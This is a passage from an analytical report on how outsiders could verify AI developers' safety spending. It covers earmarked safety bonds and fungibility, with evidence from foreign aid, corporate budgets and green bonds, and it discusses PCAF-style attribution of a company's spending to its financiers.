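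A developer that sets aside safety money in a wholly owned subsidiary still controls that money, because a parent can normally change the subsidiary's rules, replace its managers, and take back money that the subsidiary doesn't owe to others. Giving the money to an independent charity separates it much more firmly, because the developer can't simply recall a completed gift and the charity's board must use it for the charity's purposes. However, the developer would also give up control of the research, which may be more than it is willing to do to make its spending verifiable.

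### Payments to outside researchers

Payments to outside researchers are the easiest part of a developer's safety spending to confirm, because someone else receives the money. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund can confirm whether it received the money, and the researchers it supports can confirm their own grants, so a checker could verify most of this without seeing OpenAI's accounts.

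The confirmation covers where the money went but not where it came from. Money can also be pooled at the receiving end. The Alignment Project has several backers, so unless it assigns projects to specific backers, nobody can tell which researcher OpenAI's $7.5 million supported. This matters little if the question is how much OpenAI gave to alignment research.

To link the money it raises to a specific use, a developer would have to pay the recipient directly from a restricted account, as the example company does with its $40 million of grants. A checker could then follow the money from the bond's buyers to the account and on to the research body, and a bank or the recipient could confirm each step.

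However, a payment of $7.5 million would be only 1.25 percent of the example company's planned safety spending for the year. Most of the rest would go to its own staff and computing, so no outside recipient could confirm it. Outsiders could confirm a larger share if a developer paid other organisations to do more of the work, but some safety research needs access to unreleased models that the developer would be reluctant to share.

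### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a separate entity, has holdings far larger than any of these sums. Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to the new fund. It issued 846,840,960 shares to this wholly owned subsidiary, according to Mint's report on the prospectus. That is slightly under 5 percent of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. At the offering price of $83, the fund's shares were worth about $70.3 billion.

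Anthropic owns and controls the fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* describes it as a limited liability company and notes that Anthropic planned to explain the fund's governance in the coming months. Until it does, outsiders can't tell who will approve donations. Anthropic's board can add up to another 2 percent of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate trust that chooses most of that board, is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees therefore have some indirect influence over the fund, but that influence doesn't commit the fund to any particular use.

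None of the fund's announced terms reserves money for safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it might explore large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations", and that AI's effects on jobs are an example of a problem that may need bolder action. The only uses Anthropic firmly ruled out for the fund's equity were lobbying and political giving. Safety research would presumably qualify, but the fund could give all its money to displaced workers and still keep to its stated purpose.

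The fund also can't show where the cash from Anthropic's share offering went. Anthropic created new shares and issued them to a company it owns, so no outside investor paid for them. Under US rules, such shares don't count as outstanding in Anthropic's consolidated accounts, which combine the parent with its subsidiaries. The $70.3 billion is about two-thirds of the $104.8 billion that Anthropic collected from the offering and the private placement, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of that money. If the fund sells shares in 2028 to pay for a safety laboratory, the cash will come from whoever buys them.

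Outsiders may also have trouble telling which gifts come from the fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes a $50 million donation to the city of San Francisco that a company representative said did not come from the fund. Without that statement, readers would have had good reason to assume it did. Published accounts for the fund would remove the doubt, and Anthropic could include them in the report it has promised on its progress towards its public benefit mission.

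### Donation matching

Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for donation matching in the third quarter of 2026 comes from a different arrangement, in which employees pledge some of their shares to charity and the company adds shares of its own. Business Standard reports that about half of the employees take part. According to UA.News, Anthropic contributes three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, and it has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September.

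Employees choose which causes receive the money, within terms the company sets. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to organisations connected with AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good). But the reported terms don't require employees to fund safety research, and an employee who pledges shares to a hospital gets the same match.

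The charge is "non-cash" because Anthropic recorded the cost of shares it promised, not money it paid. Existing shareholders bear that cost, since each will own a slightly smaller part of the company. The charge also covers July to September, before the November offering, so the offering's proceeds could not have funded it even if Anthropic had paid in cash.

The matching programme may still matter more to safety research outside the company than any safety bond would. TechCrunch estimates the company's contribution at about $53 billion, though the amount depends on the share price when the gifts are made and on whether employees keep their pledges. If 5 percent of that went to safety research, the research would receive $2.65 billion, more than four times what the example company plans to spend in a year. That money would not be part of Anthropic's own research budget, so adding the $2.0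 billion charge to an estimate of that budget would be a mistake.

The shares will be difficult to trace to their final use. Some will go to donor-advised funds, in which a sponsoring charity legally owns the gift and the donor recommends when and where to spend it. Years can pass between the gift and the spending. US charities list many of their grants in public returns, so an outsider may eventually see that a sponsor paid a safety laboratory, but the sponsor does not have to identify in the return the donor who recommended the payment.

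## Why traced money may add nothing: fungibility inside a company

Tracing can show that a bond's proceeds paid for safety research, but the company may have planned to pay for the same research anyway. Suppose a student has set aside $300 for textbooks when her grandmother sends her $200 to spend on textbooks. She spends the gift and $100 of her own money on the books, which leaves her $200 for concert tickets. The receipts show that the gift bought books, but she has no more books than she would have had without it.

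A company can do the same with earmarked money. How much the money adds depends mainly on what the company would have spent without it.

### A model of an earmark

Let B be the company's research and development budget before the earmarked money arrives, s the share of its budget that it chooses to spend on safety, and E the amount earmarked for safety. Without the earmark, the company spends sB on safety. With it, the company has B + E in total and would like to spend s(B + E) on safety, but it must spend at least E. It therefore spends whichever is larger:

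safety spending = max(E, s(B + E))

The additional spending is this amount minus sB.

For the example company, B is $10 billion and s is 6 percent, so it would spend $600 million on safety research without an earmark. Suppose it sells a $400 million safety bond. Ignoring bankers' fees, its budget rises to $10.4 billion, and 6 percent of that is $624 million. This is more than the bond requires, so the requirement doesn't constrain the company. The bond pays for $400 million of the safety research and the company's own money pays for the other $224 million. Safety research gets only $24 million more than it would have without the bond, and the $376 million of its own money that the company would otherwise have spent on safety goes to the rest of its research and development. The allocation report would still truthfully show that $400 million went to safety research.

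If the earmark is $1 billion, however, the company would like to spend 6 percent of $11 billion, or $660 million, on safety, but the terms require it to spend the full $1 billion. Safety spending rises by $400 million, from $600 million to $1 billion. The table gives the results for a few other amounts.

| Earmark | What the company would choose to spend on safety | What it spends | Increase over $600 million |
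| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $606 million | $606 million | $6 million |
| $400 million | $624 million | $624 million | $24 million |
| $638 million | $638 million | $638 million | $38 million |
| $1 billion | $660 million | $1 billion | $400 million |
| $2 billion | $720 million | $2 billion | $1.4 billion |

Each earmarked dollar adds 6 cents to safety spending until the earmarked total reaches sB/(1 − s), which is about $638 million here. Each dollar above that amount adds a full dollar.

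The earmark didn't cause even the $24 million increase. The company would also have spent $624 million on safety if it had raised the $400 million for general corporate purposes and added it to the research budget. With $1 billion of unrestricted money, it would have spent $660 million on safety, so the restriction accounts for $340 million of the $400 million increase and the extra money accounts for the remaining $60 million.

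Earmarks therefore add the most safety spending at companies that planned to spend the least on it. A developer with the same budget that planned to spend only 1 percent of it on safety, or $100 million, would have to raise that to $400 million after selling the same bond. The bond would add $300 million there and $24 million at the example company, although the two companies' allocation reports could be identical.

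### What the model assumes

In the model, the bond adds to the research budget. But the company might otherwise have sold an ordinary bond for the same amount, or it might already have more cash than it wants to spend on research. In either case, its research budget stays at $10 billion, it spends the $600 million it had planned to spend on safety, and the $400 million bond adds nothing. A $1 billion bond would still add $400 million to safety spending, all of it taken from other research.

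The model also assumes that the company would divide new money in the same proportions as its existing budget. A developer that thinks its safety teams are short of computing power might give them 20 percent of any new money, so the $400 million would add $80 million to safety spending. If it thinks those teams already have as many people as they can manage, it might give them 1 percent, or $4 million.

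A narrow earmark can look more effective than it is. Suppose a company had planned to spend $5 million on safety tests by outside laboratories, and an investor provides $50 million reserved for those tests. Spending on outside tests rises tenfold. But the company can cut its other safety work, and if it still wants to spend 6 percent of its budget on safety overall, total safety spending rises by only $3 million.

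Refinancing weakens an earmark too. If the terms of the $1 billion bond let the company use half of it to reimburse itself for last year's safety costs, the company has to spend only $500 million on new work. That is less than the $660 million it would choose to spend, so the bond adds $60 million instead of $400 million.

Finally, the model assumes that managers can and want to withdraw the company's own money from safety research as soon as the earmarked money arrives. Economists have tested this assumption more than the others, though not on AI developers.

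### Evidence from foreign aid

A government that receives a loan for schools can spend less of its tax revenue on schools and more on its army. Economists can look for this because governments publish their spending by sector. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) uses annual data for 1971 to 1990 to estimate how government spending changed when concessionary loans (loans on easier terms than the market offers) were made for particular sectors. A loan for agriculture is fully fungible if each dollar raises spending on agriculture by no more than a dollar of general revenue would, and not fungible at all if each dollar raises that spending by a whole dollar.

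Their model covers the cases in between with a parameter φ (phi), the fraction of the earmarked money that the recipient can treat as unrestricted. The rest adds to the sector's spending in full. If the example company also spends some of its own money on safety, its safety spending would rise by (1 − φ)E + sφE. For a $400 million bond, that is $24 million if φ is 1, $212 million if φ is 0.5 and the full $400 million if φ is 0.

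The simplest estimates of φ for a sample of 14 developing countries were 1.08 for agriculture, 0.65 for energy and 0.09 for transport and communication. A company that treated its $400 million bond as these governments treated energy loans would add about $156 million to its safety spending. If it treated the bond as they treated transport and communication loans, it would add about $366 million.

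The results for education and health are much weaker. The simplest estimates were too imprecise to rule out either full fungibility or none. The paper's summary counts education among the sectors where governments diverted aid, but the paper's other estimates for education range from −2.99 to 1.57, and a fraction must lie between 0 and 1.

Governments can also use aid to cut taxes, much as a company could use new money to pay a dividend or buy back shares. In the 14 countries, an extra dollar of aid went with 95 cents of extra government spending, but in a larger sample of 38 countries the figure was only 33 cents. The results vary too much with the choice of countries for the exact numbers to be applied to a company. The more useful finding is that the same governments diverted money in some sectors and not in others.

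Feyzioglu and colleagues are unsure why the transport money stayed in transport, but they suggest two reasons. Lenders to that sector often required the government to pay a significant part of the cost itself. Transport projects also come in large units, so a government has little room to trim its own share. A developer's investors could likewise require it to match their money. If the example company had to match the $400 million dollar for dollar with its own funds, it would have to spend at least $800 million on safety, an increase of $200 million. The second reason applies less to a developer, which can cut safety research by one researcher or one experiment at a time.

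The paper also explains why donors can't easily prevent diversion by telling a government to spend last year's amount plus the aid. If the government's other income changes a lot from year to year, last year's budget is a poor guide to what it would have spent without the aid. The problem would be worse at a fast-growing AI developer. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a safety budget that matched the previous year's would have fallen steeply as a share of total spending. The paper suggests linking aid to a government's whole spending programme instead. The closest corporate equivalent is a promise about total safety spending.

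Money can also stay in the right sector without going to the intended use. In *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid*, Van de Walle and Mu (2007) used a local survey designed for the purpose to study a World Bank project in Vietnam. The project was meant to rehabilitate 5,000 kilometres of district and commune roads (World Bank, *Funding what the donor intended*). If the aid had been fully fungible, it would have made little or no difference to how much road the communes repaired.

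The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for* found that communities in the project built and repaired significantly more road than communities outside it, with no effect on other kinds of infrastructure. Although the project had emphasised repairing old roads, the communities spent more on new ones. Economists call it a *flypaper effect* when money stays in the sector it was given for, as it did here.

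A safety earmark could work the same way. An investor might fund interpretability research and find that the company's total safety spending rises, but that most of the increase goes to filters that block dangerous requests, which the company needs for its products anyway. The investor might be content with that, but only if their definition of safety includes the filters.

Whether the money passes through the recipient's budget may also matter. Van de Sijpe, in *Is foreign aid fungible*, separates aid for education and health that appears in the government's budget from aid that doesn't, such as advisers and training that donors pay for directly. He finds that this off-budget aid displaced little of the governments' own spending. A donor who pays a university to study a developer's models is in a similar position, because the developer never has the money to reallocate. The developer could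 still do less of its own research on the same subject, but it would first have to decide that the university's work was a good substitute.

### Evidence from companies

Companies can move money more easily than governments because they don't need a parliament's approval. Economists have studied how they do it in firms with several divisions, where cash from one business can pay for investment in another.

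Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) studies diversified companies after oil prices fell in 1986, which cut their oil income without directly making their other businesses less profitable. The companies significantly reduced investment outside oil, compared with the median for each industry, mainly in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. Schnure's *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997) reports that Lamont's sample had 26 companies and that the average cut was about 1.5 percent of a division's sales.

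Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, thinks Lamont misread the evidence. If a shortage of cash had forced the cuts, total cash flow should have fallen by more than total investment, but this happened at only 12 of the 26 companies. Cash flow rose at six of the 26. DuPont's, for example, rose by over $750 million from 1985 to 1986, yet the company cut its capital spending by $309 million. The group's cash and liquid securities grew by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion, and many of the companies bought back shares. Schnure concludes that most of them probably invested less because they had fewer projects worth paying for.

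This dispute may not matter much for safety earmarks, because the earmarked money could add nothing to safety spending on either account. If Lamont is right, companies treat cash from different businesses as one pool, so money earmarked for one use can free money for another. If Schnure is right, cash-rich companies set their investment budgets without much regard to how much cash they have. A $400 million safety bond would then add nothing to such a company's research budget, as in the version of the model where B doesn't grow.

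When it went public, Anthropic looked more like one of Schnure's companies, because it already had far more cash than it needed for the purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027. A small developer running out of money would fit Lamont's account better.

*An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) used a far larger sample of about 3,000 diversified companies between 1980 and 1992. It examined whether investment by each company's smallest division followed that division's own cash flow or that of the other divisions. In companies with at least five divisions, the smallest division's investment followed the other divisions' cash flow, and its own cash flow made no statistically significant difference.

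That is close to what the fungibility model predicts, though the cash was unrestricted ordinary income. Also, unlike a small division, a safety team earns no income and depends entirely on managers for its funding.

### Evidence from green bonds

Green bonds are the closest parallel to a safety bond. *Green Bonds* (Lam and Wurgler, 2024) looked at the first green bond from each of 86 American companies and 109 states, cities and other public bodies. For the 60 companies and 95 public bodies with enough information, it compared what the bond paid for with what the issuer had done before. The table gives the share of the money in each category.

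| What the green bond paid for | Companies | Public bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinancing ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Buying a green asset that someone else already used | 3% | 2% |
| Expanding or continuing a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| A new project of a kind the issuer had done before | 33% | 25% |
| A new project with a green feature that was new for the issuer | 2% | 2% |

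The 2 percent in the last row covers projects that Lam and Wurgler classed as new for the issuer, whether or not they would have happened without the bond. A utility that builds a third wind farm only because it could sell a green bond would fall in the fourth row, although the whole project depended on the bond. A company that had already decided to buy its first electric vans would fall in the last row even if the bond made no difference. The refinancing figure is more informative because money that repays old debt doesn't directly pay for anything new, though refinancing can leave the issuer with more room to borrow for its next project.

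Their categories would suit a safety bond fairly well. The first would cover debt that had paid for earlier safety work, the third another year's pay for an existing interpretability team, the fourth a new team of the usual kind, and the last a type of research the developer had never done. An allocation report that divided the money this way would still not prove additionality, but readers would learn much more from it than from a total.

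Other studies of green bonds look at the issuer as a whole. Flammer's *Corporate Green Bonds* (2021) found that companies' environmental ratings improved and their carbon emissions fell after they issued green bonds, compared with similar companies that didn't issue them. Ehlers, Mojon and Packer's *Green bonds and carbon emissions* (2020) found no strong evidence that issuers' emissions fell relative to their revenue, and proposed rating companies by their overall emissions instead of labelling individual bonds. A later paper by Flammer, also titled *Green bonds and carbon emissions* (2023), examined US states and found that green bonds were associated with lower emissions afterwards. States that issue many green bonds may also have stricter climate policies, so that result doesn't establish whether the bonds caused the reduction.

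Flammer's 2021 result could be right even if the money from green bonds is completely fungible. She interprets the bonds as a signal to investors that a company is serious about the environment. A company that already planned to cut its emissions has more reason to send this signal, and its emissions would fall whether or not the bond paid for anything new. Similarly, if developers that issue safety bonds spent more on safety than those that don't, the bonds might be good evidence of the developers' intentions without having changed their budgets.

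A bond could also change a budget by making some projects cheaper to finance, but Lam and Wurgler report that American green bonds save their issuers between zero and a few *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) of interest. A saving of five basis points on $400 million would be $200,000 a year, less than a third of the cost of one safety researcher in the example company. Buyers also don't seem to reward the more ambitious bonds. Yields were identical in 13 of 20 offerings where public bodies sold matching green and ordinary bonds on the same day. In the other seven, the differences were tiny and unrelated to what the money paid for. Green bond funds didn't favour the more ambitious bonds either. A developer that sold a safety bond to similar buyers could expect little financial penalty for spending the money on work it had already planned.

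### How much would stay with safety at an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI developers, and one would be hard to do without their internal budgets. The evidence from aid suggests that earmarked money can increase spending on its intended purpose, so the assumption of full fungibility may be too pessimistic. But the conditions that seem to have made this possible are often missing at a developer. A road needs particular land and machinery, while safety experiments run on computing that a company like Anthropic shares among all its workloads. Managers could therefore give the safety teams $130 million of computing funded by a bond and cut their ordinary allocation by a similar amount, perhaps just by changing who gets priority.

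Researchers are only slightly harder to move to other work than computing power. Someone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests has most of the skills needed to train them to write better code. The developer may not need to reassign anyone, because it can leave a safety post empty when someone resigns and hire for a product team instead. Some specialists would be less useful elsewhere, and some would quit rather than work on products. Their refusal would protect safety funding more than the wording of most earmarks would.

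Budgets also tend to adjust slowly, which is another reason for optimism. In all the main regressions of Shin and Stulz, the best predictor of a division's investment was its investment the year before. Suppose the example company receives a $400 million earmark every year and its own planned budget doesn't change. Managers want to withdraw $376 million of the company's own money from safety, but they withdraw only half of that in the first year, three-quarters in the second and seven-eighths in the third. The earmark then adds $212 million, $118 million and $71 million. Over the three years, safety research gains about $400 million of the $1.2 billion, far more than the $72 million it would gain if managers adjusted immediately.

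However, Shin and Stulz argue that each division's *share* of the budget stays constant, which would help safety research much less. If the example company always gives safety 6 percent, the earmark adds exactly the $24 million that the model predicts. Slow adjustment protects the safety teams only if managers are reluctant to cut the dollar amount those teams already get.

Rapid growth removes most of that protection. Suppose the example company's budget doubles to $20 billion, so that 6 percent is $1.2 billion. With a $400 million earmark, it would want to spend $1.224 billion on safety, including $824 million of its own money, which is $224 million more than it spent the year before. No one would lose a job or any computing, and the safety teams would probably feel well treated. But the earmark would still displace $376 million, because without it the company would have contributed $1.2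 billion of its own money. At a developer growing this fast, stable or rising safety budgets are poor evidence that earmarked money is additional.

A public earmark might also change how much the company wants to spend on safety. The head of a safety team could point to it whenever computing was scarce, and managers might fear the embarrassment of being seen to shift the company's own money away from safety. Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) gives a theoretical reason to think this kind of bargaining matters. In their model, division managers who increase their bargaining power can get larger budgets than their projects deserve, and stronger divisions end up subsidizing weaker ones. Scharfstein and Stein regard this as wasteful, though someone who thinks developers spend too little on safety might welcome it.

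The effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. If the publicity raised the example company's preferred share from 6 to 7 percent, the company would spend $728 million on safety after selling the $400 million bond, an increase of $128 million. More than $100 million of that increase would come from the higher share. For safety spending to rise by the full $400 million, the share would have to reach about 9.6 percent.

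But the same publicity could work against the safety teams. When they ask for more of the ordinary budget, a finance director could answer that they already have $400 million of their own. If that argument lowered the preferred share only slightly, to 5.75 percent, the company would spend $598 million on safety, less than it had planned before selling the bond. The allocation report would show $400 million in either case.

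## Attributing a company's spending to those who finance it

Counterparty attribution assigns each financier a proportional share of the company's total safety spending, regardless of earmarks. Banks and fund managers already report greenhouse gas emissions this way, because they provide much of their finance for general corporate purposes and can't trace a particular loan to a specific source of emissions.

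### The formula for financed emissions

Many of them use rules from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015 and which had more than 670 participants by November 2025. The current edition, PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025), gives this formula for finance with no known use:

financed emissions = (outstanding amount ÷ company value) × company's yearly emissions

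The fraction in brackets is the *attribution factor*. For a loan, the outstanding amount is what the borrower still owes, so the lender's share falls to zero as the borrower repays. For shares in a listed company, the outstanding amount is their market value. A listed company's value is its *enterprise value including cash*, which is the market value of all its shares plus the book value of its debt and of any stakes that outsiders hold in its subsidiaries.

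PCAF does not subtract cash when it values a company, though analysts often do. Subtracting it can make the shares of emissions assigned to shareholders and lenders add up to more than 100 percent. In PCAF's example, a company has equity of 50, debt of 50 and cash of 20. Without the cash, its value is 80, so each group is assigned 50/80 of the emissions, or about 63 percent. With the cash included, its value is 100 and each group is assigned 50 percent. The choice would matter for a developer with as much cash as Anthropic.

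A dollar of debt counts the same as a dollar of equity, because PCAF regards both as equally important to the company's financing. This is a convention. A shareholder may have votes and a bondholder usually has none, but the formula ignores the difference. (An investor that actually controls the company has to report all of its emissions as the investor's own.)

Private companies have no market price, so PCAF uses the equity and debt on their balance sheets. Book equity is roughly what shareholders have paid in, plus past profits and minus past losses, and at a fast-growing company it can be far below what investors think the shares are worth. If a bank has lent $5 billion to a private developer with $100 billion of book equity and debt, the bank's attribution factor is 5 percent. If the developer then lists its shares and the market values the whole company at $1 trillion, the factor drops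 to 0.5 percent, although the loan has not changed. If a start-up's losses have wiped out its book equity, PCAF sets equity to zero and the lenders' share becomes 100 percent.

### When the use of the money is known

PCAF's general principle is to "follow the money" as far as possible, and the formula above is for cases where the money can't be traced beyond the company. The 2025 edition added a method for finance that goes to specific assets, including most green bonds. The method assigns a green bond a share of each asset's emissions based on how much of that asset the bond financed. An investor who owns a tenth of the bond then takes a tenth of the bond's emissions. If the bond paid for an entire wind farm, that investor reports a tenth of the wind farm's emissions and none from the issuer's coal plants.

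The investor needs evidence, such as a contract or an allocation report, that the money goes only to specific assets. A "green" label on the bond is not enough, and the calculation must use the assets' actual emissions. Even so, PCAF expects the method to give green bond investors lower emissions figures than the company-wide formula would.

For bonds whose projects stay on the issuer's own balance sheet, PCAF recommends the method but does not require it, and investors can use company-wide figures if they lack project data. Investors also normally use company-wide figures for money the issuer hasn't yet allocated, on the reasoning that this cash supports the issuer's ordinary business in the meantime.

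If the green bond's buyers take only the wind farm's emissions, the other financiers should take more of the coal plants'. PCAF therefore recommends that they remove the bond and its assets from both parts of the formula:

financed emissions = outstanding amount ÷ (company value − green bond debt) × (company emissions − emissions of the bond's assets)

An investor who holds both a green bond and general-purpose finance in the same company, and uses project figures for the green bond, generally has to make this adjustment. They can skip it if the issuer doesn't publish the necessary figures or if the adjustment would make no material difference.

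### The EU's Green Asset Ratio

European banks have a different measure, the *Green Asset Ratio*, which is the share of a bank's loans and investments, after certain exclusions, that finances activities meeting the criteria of the EU taxonomy. If a bank lends a utility €100 million for general purposes and 30 percent of the utility's turnover meets the criteria, €30 million of the loan counts as green. If the bank instead lends the utility €100 million for a wind farm that meets the criteria, the whole loan counts, regardless of how much coal the utility burns elsewhere.

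For general-purpose finance, financial firms must use the figures their counterparties disclose (European Commission, 2025), so a bank can't choose the percentage itself. The European Commission's *Template for the KPIs of credit institutions* shows that banks do the calculation twice, once with each company's green share of turnover and once with its green share of capital spending. The two results can differ widely. A utility that earns its income from coal but is building only wind farms would have a low green share of turnover and a high green share of capital spending.

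The European Commission's *Regulation 2026/73* (2026) changed the rules from 1 January 2026 but kept the distinction between finance for specific activities and finance for the whole company. Banks no longer have to assess earmarked assets that make up less than 10 percent of their category. Mondaq's *Omnibus update EU taxonomy delegated act enters into force* notes that this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose loans or shares, which banks still count using the company's own percentage.

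Two other changes make the ratio less informative. According to a European Commission summary, the ratio now leaves out companies that are not subject to sustainability reporting. For a transitional period, a bank can also skip the detailed figures by stating that it does not claim its activities meet the taxonomy's criteria. The rules may change again, since the Commission has promised a fuller review. AFME, a bank lobby group, wants that review to simplify the ratio further (*Briefing note EU Taxonomy Disclosures DA substantive review 2026*, 2026).

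### From emissions to safety spending

PCAF wrote its formula to attribute greenhouse gas emissions, so applying it to safety spending is only an illustration. Suppose a bank has lent the example company $5 billion for general corporate purposes. The company's equity plus debt, including the loan, is worth $1 trillion, so the attribution factor is 0.5 percent. The bank's share of the $600 million of safety spending is $3 million a year.

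A ratio modelled on the Green Asset Ratio would give a much larger number for the same loan. The example company spends 6 percent of its research and development budget on safety, so 6 percent of the $5 billion loan, or $300 million, would count as safety lending. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives a share of one year's spending and the second gives a portion of a loan. A bank that wanted to look generous would publish the second because it is larger.

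The $3 million also depends on the share price. If the company's value halves to $500 billion, the $5 billion loan becomes 1 percent of it, and the safety spending attributed to the bank doubles to $6 million, even though the safety work hasn't changed. A rise in the share price has the opposite effect. Anthropic's shares jumped 38 percent in their stock market debut, which would have cut the portion attributed to a lender by roughly a quarter.

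A shareholder's figure changes differently because the shares lose value along with the company. The table assumes that the example company has $900 billion of equity and $100 billion of debt, and that the whole $500 billion loss falls on the equity.

| Financier | Share of safety spending before the fall | Share after the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank owed $5 billion | $3 million | $6 million |
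| Investor whose shares were worth $5 billion | $3 million | $2.7 million |
| All lenders | $60 million | $120 million |
| All shareholders | $540 million | $480 million |

The investor's shares are now worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.44 percent of the smaller company. Her $3 million falls slightly because debt now makes up a larger part of the company's value. If the company had no debt, the $3 million wouldn't change, because her holding would be the same fraction of the company at any price.

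PCAF knows that market prices affect its results. It requires every institution to report unadjusted figures and allows adjusted ones only if the institution shows them separately and explains the method.

Another problem is that PCAF designed its rules to err on the side of overstating emissions. For instance, a financier that is unsure about some parts of a company's value may leave them out, which makes the attribution factor slightly larger. This is cautious for emissions because a larger number looks worse, but a larger number looks better for safety spending, so the same rule would let financiers overstate their share of it. A cautious rule for safety spending would use the highest reasonable company value.

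### Compared with tracing

Counterparty attribution requires far less data than tracing. Tracing the $5 billion would require bank records, withdrawal rules, payroll entries and computing logs. The formula requires only the size of the loan, the value of the company and its total safety spending. Anyone can find or estimate the value of a listed company. Total safety spending is harder to obtain, because the company has to define it, add it up and publish it.

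PCAF has methods for filling gaps in emissions data that wouldn't work for safety spending. If a company doesn't report its emissions, a bank can estimate them from its fuel use or production, or less reliably from its revenue and an industry average. PCAF scores data quality from 1, for verified company figures, to 5, for the roughest estimates. An industry average is tolerable for a cement maker because making cement releases carbon dioxide whoever does it. But an AI developer can sell a popular model and spend almost nothing on safety, so an industry average would credit its financiers with research that nobody did.

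Attribution can, in principle, count a company's spending exactly once, because the shares of all its lenders and shareholders add up to 100 percent if they use the same company value on the same date. MSCI, a financial data company, advises investors to value their holding and the company on the same day, and to update the attribution factor when they buy or sell. A fund that holds shares in both Anthropic and Google could still count some of Anthropic's safety research twice, once directly and once through Google's stake, if Google reported a share of that research.

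Mixing attribution with tracing can cause much larger errors. Suppose the example company's $1,000 billion includes a $400 million safety bond. The company has spent all of the bond on safety research this year, and the bond's buyers report the full $400 million. If the other financiers make PCAF's adjustment, they divide the remaining $200 million of the company's $600 million safety spending among themselves, and the share of the bank that lent $5 billion falls from $3 million to $1 million. If they don't adjust, they report almost $600 million, which brings the total claimed by all financiers to nearly $1 billion. Tracing alone can also count the same work twice if two bonds refinance the same salaries, but a single register of allocated costs would reveal that.

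Investors can apply PCAF's green bond method every year because a wind farm financed by the bond keeps running for as long as the bond is outstanding. If a bond instead pays for this year's research salaries, there is no spending to attribute next year, even if the bond has nine years to run. A version of the method for safety spending would have to specify whether bondholders then report nothing or go back to reporting a share of the whole company's spending.

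The two approaches also give different results for shares bought from another investor. In Anthropic's public offering, buyers paid existing shareholders roughly $2 billion for their shares, so tracing can't connect that money to any of the company's safety research. PCAF's formula assigns the sellers' portion of the company's activity to the buyers and treats them the same as those who bought new shares for the same price. This is reasonable for showing who owns the company now, but it would be misleading for the buyers to claim that they had funded its research.

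The attributed share also depends on when holdings are measured. PCAF tells institutions to take their holdings at a fixed date, usually the end of their financial year, and use them to attribute the company's emissions for the whole year. An investor who buys shares two weeks before that date is therefore attributed a full year of emissions for them, although PCAF leaves out assets that the institution intends to hold only briefly. If the seller's year ends in June and the buyer's in December, both may report emissions for the same shares over overlapping periods.

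Neither approach shows that the financing caused any safety spending. The bank's attributed share would be $3 million a year whether its loan enlarged the research budget or replaced another loan.

### The case for counting the whole company

Counterparty attribution is useful because financiers can't improve their figures by choosing which part of the company to finance. A bank that reports $3 million of the example company's safety spending should, by the same arithmetic, also report $47 million of the company's other research and development.

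The method also does not attribute more safety spending to financiers for buying a labelled bond. Tracing would let the buyers of the $400 million safety bond say they had paid for $400 million of safety research. If every financier used the company-wide formula, their share would be $240,000 a year, the same as for buyers of $400 million of the company's ordinary bonds. The company could still sell safety bonds, but relabelling research it had already planned would not improve anyone's figure. Ehlers, Mojon and Packer's proposal to rate whole companies rests on similar reasoning.

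PCAF and the European Union both give up some of this advantage by assessing earmarked finance by the project it funds. This makes sense for emissions because a wind farm's output is separate from a coal plant's, and the money may have built the wind farm. Safety research shares staff and computing with a developer's other work, so the separation is much less convincing. A safety version of the formula would therefore work better if it used the company-wide share for everyone, including buyers of safety bonds, unless the money went to a separate organisation.

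Attributed dollars are still a poor way to compare developers. The example company spends $600 on safety for every $1 million of its value. A rival with the same budget and safety teams, but twice the share price and no debt, would spend $300 per $1 million and look half as committed. PCAF gives an example of the same distortion in which four companies' emissions stay the same while their share prices rise by 20 percent, and a fund's emissions per $1 million invested fall by about 10 percent. PCAF recommends that fund managers correct for this using the average change in company values, and publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

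Such a correction adjusts for a rise in the whole market, but not for a rise in one developer's share price because investors favour it. Safety spending as a share of the research budget, 6 percent at the example company, doesn't depend on the share price. An investor deciding which developer to finance would learn more from that percentage and the $600 million total than from the share of that total attributed to her.

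## Deciding what counts as safety spending and adding it up

The example company's 6 percent depends on which work it counts as safety work. No accounting standard defines safety work. Costs come in as salaries, chip rental and invoices, and someone has to decide which of them to include. If managers decide after the year ends, when they know what everything cost, they can choose the definition that gives the total they want.

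### Safety work that also serves the product

Most safety work has some commercial use. The table lists activities roughly in order of how much they help the product, starting with the least helpful.

| Activity | What it involves | Why a company might pay for it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network | Regulators and customers may expect the tests |
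| Interpretability | Studying what goes on inside a model | It can help engineers find the cause of a fault |
| Alignment research | Getting models to act as their developers intend | Customers want models that follow instructions |
| Misuse safeguards | Filtering dangerous requests and watching for abuse | A scandal or lawsuit could cost more |
| Security | Protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | A thief would have the product |
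| Training from human feedback | Collecting people's ratings of answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer | It turns a raw text predictor into an assistant people will pay for |

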